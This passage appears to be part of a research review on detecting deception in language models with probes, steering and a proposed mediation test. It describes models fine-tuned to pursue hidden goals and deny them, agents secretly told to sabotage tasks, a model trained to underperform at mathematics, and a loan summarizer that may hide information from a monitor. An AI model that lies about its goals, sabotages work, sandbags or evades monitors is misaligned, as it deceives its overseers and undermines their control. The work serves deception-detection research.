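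They then built probes for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Choosing the best probe for each of ten datasets raised the average AUC from 0.689 to 0.797, though they chose after seeing the results. On synthetic data for each type, the matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16, compared with 3 expected by chance. But they generated those data by instructing the model to deceive in that way, so the match may reflect similar instructions rather than similar intentions.

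### Falsehoods that the model knows to be false

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) set intent aside and trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, or statements the model believes to be false. They inferred the model's belief from evidence in the conversation, its answer to a neutral version of the question, or training that should have instilled the belief.

Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts. In many of them, the model answers honestly or dishonestly, the user asks a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the model replies truthfully or falsely. All four combinations occur, and only the last reply determines the label. Admitting an earlier lie therefore counts as honest, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting that a lie occurred somewhere in the conversation.

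The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that were given an ordinary task and, in some runs, also told to carry out a hidden harmful one. After each step they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for "No" and "Yes". On two benchmarks, the best probes detected sabotage with AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980. The strongest text monitors, which read the agents' actions but not their reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976.

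Steps before the sabotage began counted as innocent even if the agent had already received the hidden instruction, so detecting the instruction would not have been enough. But because the researchers supplied the "No" themselves, the result shows only that activations differ between true and false denials, not that the agent meant to mislead anyone during the sabotage.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested statements that nobody could identify as false from the transcript. They used eight models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was false for one and true for the other, and a probe separated the two cases with an AUC of 0.995. For five of the eight models, the AUC for separating false denials from true ones was between 0.904 and 0.997. The lowest was 0.63, for a model trained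 to underperform at mathematics. Cooney and colleagues had found that probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fell from a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on their own models. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on deceptive and on honest replies, so 0.5 is chance.

False content in the text can't explain the new results, but fine-tuning might. Each model had been trained on many examples about its own goal, so the probe could be responding to a familiar topic. One of the eight models provides a partial check. It secretly promoted a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers but not to free users, and it told both groups that it didn't. The probe flagged 94 percent of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2 percent of those to free users. The topic was the same, so familiarity alone is not enough to trigger the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues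 suggest that the model, when talking to a free user, may not believe it has the goal.

On the hidden goals, the model's preference for an admitting over a denying answer to the follow-up question worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908. The probe may therefore detect little more than how the model would answer that question. The researchers did not intervene on the signal, so they did not test whether it contributes to the false statement.

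Training on varied lies does not always produce a general detector. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained Gemma 3 models to say whether they had just lied. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Transfer depended on surface similarity. Training on one kind of claimed inability helped with deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

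### Instructed and spontaneous deception

The formula r = o + p + i suggests comparing cases where a model deceives because it was told to with cases where it deceives without being told to. Luikham (2026) made this comparison in Llama-3.1-70B in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*. Every system prompt stated the relevant fact. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model to answer honestly, fabricate or omit. One of these prompts is about a driverless delivery that needed human help. In the spontaneous set, the prompt gave the model a reason to deceive but did not tell it to. In one example, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a faulty guard injured a worker, and reporting the injury would bring heavy fines. A user then asks whether the injury happened. A judge model labeled the spontaneous replies.

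At layer 35 of 80, averaged over the reply, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. Luikham gives 0.011 as the chance level, though it would be about 0.14 if the activations effectively used only 50 dimensions. Both similarities are well above either chance level, but the overlap is partial. At a cosine of 0.519, one direction accounts for only 27 percent of the other's squared length.

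The directions could share a signal for a mismatch between the system prompt and the reply, rather than for intent. In both sets, the system prompt states the truth and a deceptive reply contradicts or leaves out part of it.

Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the other way.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed replies | Instructed replies | 1.000 |
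| Spontaneous replies | Instructed replies | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous replies | Spontaneous replies | 0.934 |
| End of instructed prompts | Spontaneous replies | 0.893 |
| End of spontaneous prompts | End of spontaneous prompts | 0.530 |

We would expect this asymmetry if instructed deception adds a signal for the instruction to whatever signal the two kinds share. A probe trained on instructed examples can score perfectly by detecting the instruction, which spontaneous examples lack. A probe trained on spontaneous examples has to use the shared signal instead. Luikham suggests two other explanations: that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, and that its noisier labels made the probe less likely to rely on features of one setting.

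Luikham steered the model with directions taken from the last token of the prompt, adding or subtracting them in layers 19 to 32. On instructed prompts, Luikham subtracted the directions when the model had been told to deceive and added them when it had been told to be honest. The judge scored deception from 0 to 100.

| Prompts | Without steering | Instructed direction: subtracted / added | Spontaneous direction: subtracted / added |
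|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, fabrication | 6 | 1 / 85 | 4 / 46 |
| Spontaneous, omission | 50 | 17 / 76 | 14 / 88 |
| Instructed, fabrication | 93 if told to deceive, 0 if told to be honest | 7 / 78 | 38 / 22 |
| Instructed, omission | 80 if told to deceive, 1 if told to be honest | 14 / 82 | 40 / 81 |

Random directions had much smaller effects. For example, adding them on spontaneous prompts left fabrication between 4 and 7. The instructed direction therefore does affect spontaneous deception. Instructed directions transferred better overall, but mainly for fabrication. For omission on spontaneous prompts, the spontaneous direction worked slightly better both ways. Part of the asymmetry in transfer may come from the prompts, because an explicit order to be honest or deceptive works against the steering.

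Because the model rarely fabricated spontaneously, Luikham also counted how many fabricated replies became honest. Subtracting the instructed direction made 96.6 percent of them honest and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86.2 percent honest, but random directions also did so for 35 percent. The percentages imply a sample of about 29 scenarios.

### A strong steering direction from an unreadable token

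Directions from the last prompt token worked best for steering, but a probe at that token barely detected spontaneous deception (balanced accuracy 0.530, AUC 0.604). Galeone and colleagues found the opposite in their knowledge experiments, where a signal was easy to read but hard to use for control.

The two findings are compatible because averaging can reveal a difference that is too small to classify single prompts. If the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.604 means the averages for honest and deceptive cases differ by about 0.37 standard deviations. A few hundred examples are enough to estimate such a difference. Steering rescales the direction and adds it at every token in 14 layers, so it may affect the output far more than the direction does in the unsteered model.

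The probe's weak result at the last prompt token is also evidence about intent. If the model had planned to deceive before replying, and stored that plan linearly at that token, the probe should have detected it. It detected almost nothing, although the reply itself was easy to classify. Perhaps the model forms the plan only as it writes, or stores it elsewhere. Random sampling could also have determined whether the reply was deceptive, if the model was nearly as likely to answer honestly. In that case, no earlier signal could have predicted the outcome.

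### Labels for intent

Smith and colleagues object that nobody has reliable examples of strategic deception for testing a detector, partly because it is difficult to tell a strategy from a reflex. They discuss a model trained to summarize loan applications while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavored countries more critically. It may have been hiding information from the monitor, or it may just have learned a habit that earned rewards.

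Role-play is another difficulty. A popular honesty benchmark has the model play a secret service agent who conceals a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, an answer it rarely gave for prompts from real applications.

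A prompt can also change what the model believes. After Gemini was told in a prompt that it was Qwen, a different model, getting it to say otherwise was hard, so its claim to be Qwen might be sincere.

Other researchers had the same problem. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after a judge model reviewed them with full information. Gupta and colleagues found that 27 of the 150 scenarios in one deception benchmark had a version that omitted the fact the model was supposed to hide.

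Written reasoning provides better labels when it includes the model's belief. Cooney and colleagues kept only examples where the reasoning included the belief, then tested whether the belief affected the model's answers on other tasks. One model, trained to treat the user as female while denying that it knew, used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French. This is good evidence that the model holds a belief it denies, but it does not establish that the model intends to mislead. Labels from written reasoning also miss any deception that the model does not write down.

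### A mediation test that needs no intent labels

Smith and colleagues point out that researchers can still change the situation and check whether the behavior changes as a strategy would. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, and would stop if the opponent had seen the cards. Researchers could combine this test with an interchange intervention to find out whether a direction encodes the aim to mislead.

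In the factory example, researchers would compare two versions of the prompt, one in which the questioner knows nothing about the injury and one in which the questioner has already read the incident report and so can't be misled by a denial. The facts, the model's role and the threatened fines stay the same. The cause is what the questioner knows, the suspected mediator is the value along the direction, and the outcome is the log-odds of a false answer. Nobody has to label intent, because the researchers set the cause and can check the answer against the report.

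If the model denies the injury less often to the informed listener, the researchers would copy the direction's value from the uninformed run into the informed one. Any resulting rise in false answers would be the indirect effect through that direction. To measure the direct effect, they would hold the value fixed while changing what the listener knows. They would also ask the model separately what happened, and its answer should stay the same throughout if the intervention has not changed its belief about the accident.

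The explanations also predict different readings without any intervention.

| Situation | Aim to mislead | Knowing falsehood | Obeying an order to say something false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted lie to an uninformed listener | High | High | Low |
| The same lie to a listener who knows the truth | Low | High | Low |
| "Wrong answers only" | Low | High | High |
| Unprompted true but misleading answer | High | Low | Low |

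If the listener's knowledge makes no difference to the model's answers, there is no effect to mediate. The model might then be lying by reflex, or it might have overlooked what the listener knew. Even a positive result would not distinguish role-play from sincere deception, because a model playing a dishonest clerk would also have less reason to lie to an inspector who had read the report. Researchers could repeat the test with the scene openly labeled as fiction. If the direction mediated the effect equally well in the fictional scene, it would represent what the lie is meant to achieve, whether the aim belonged to the model or to the character.
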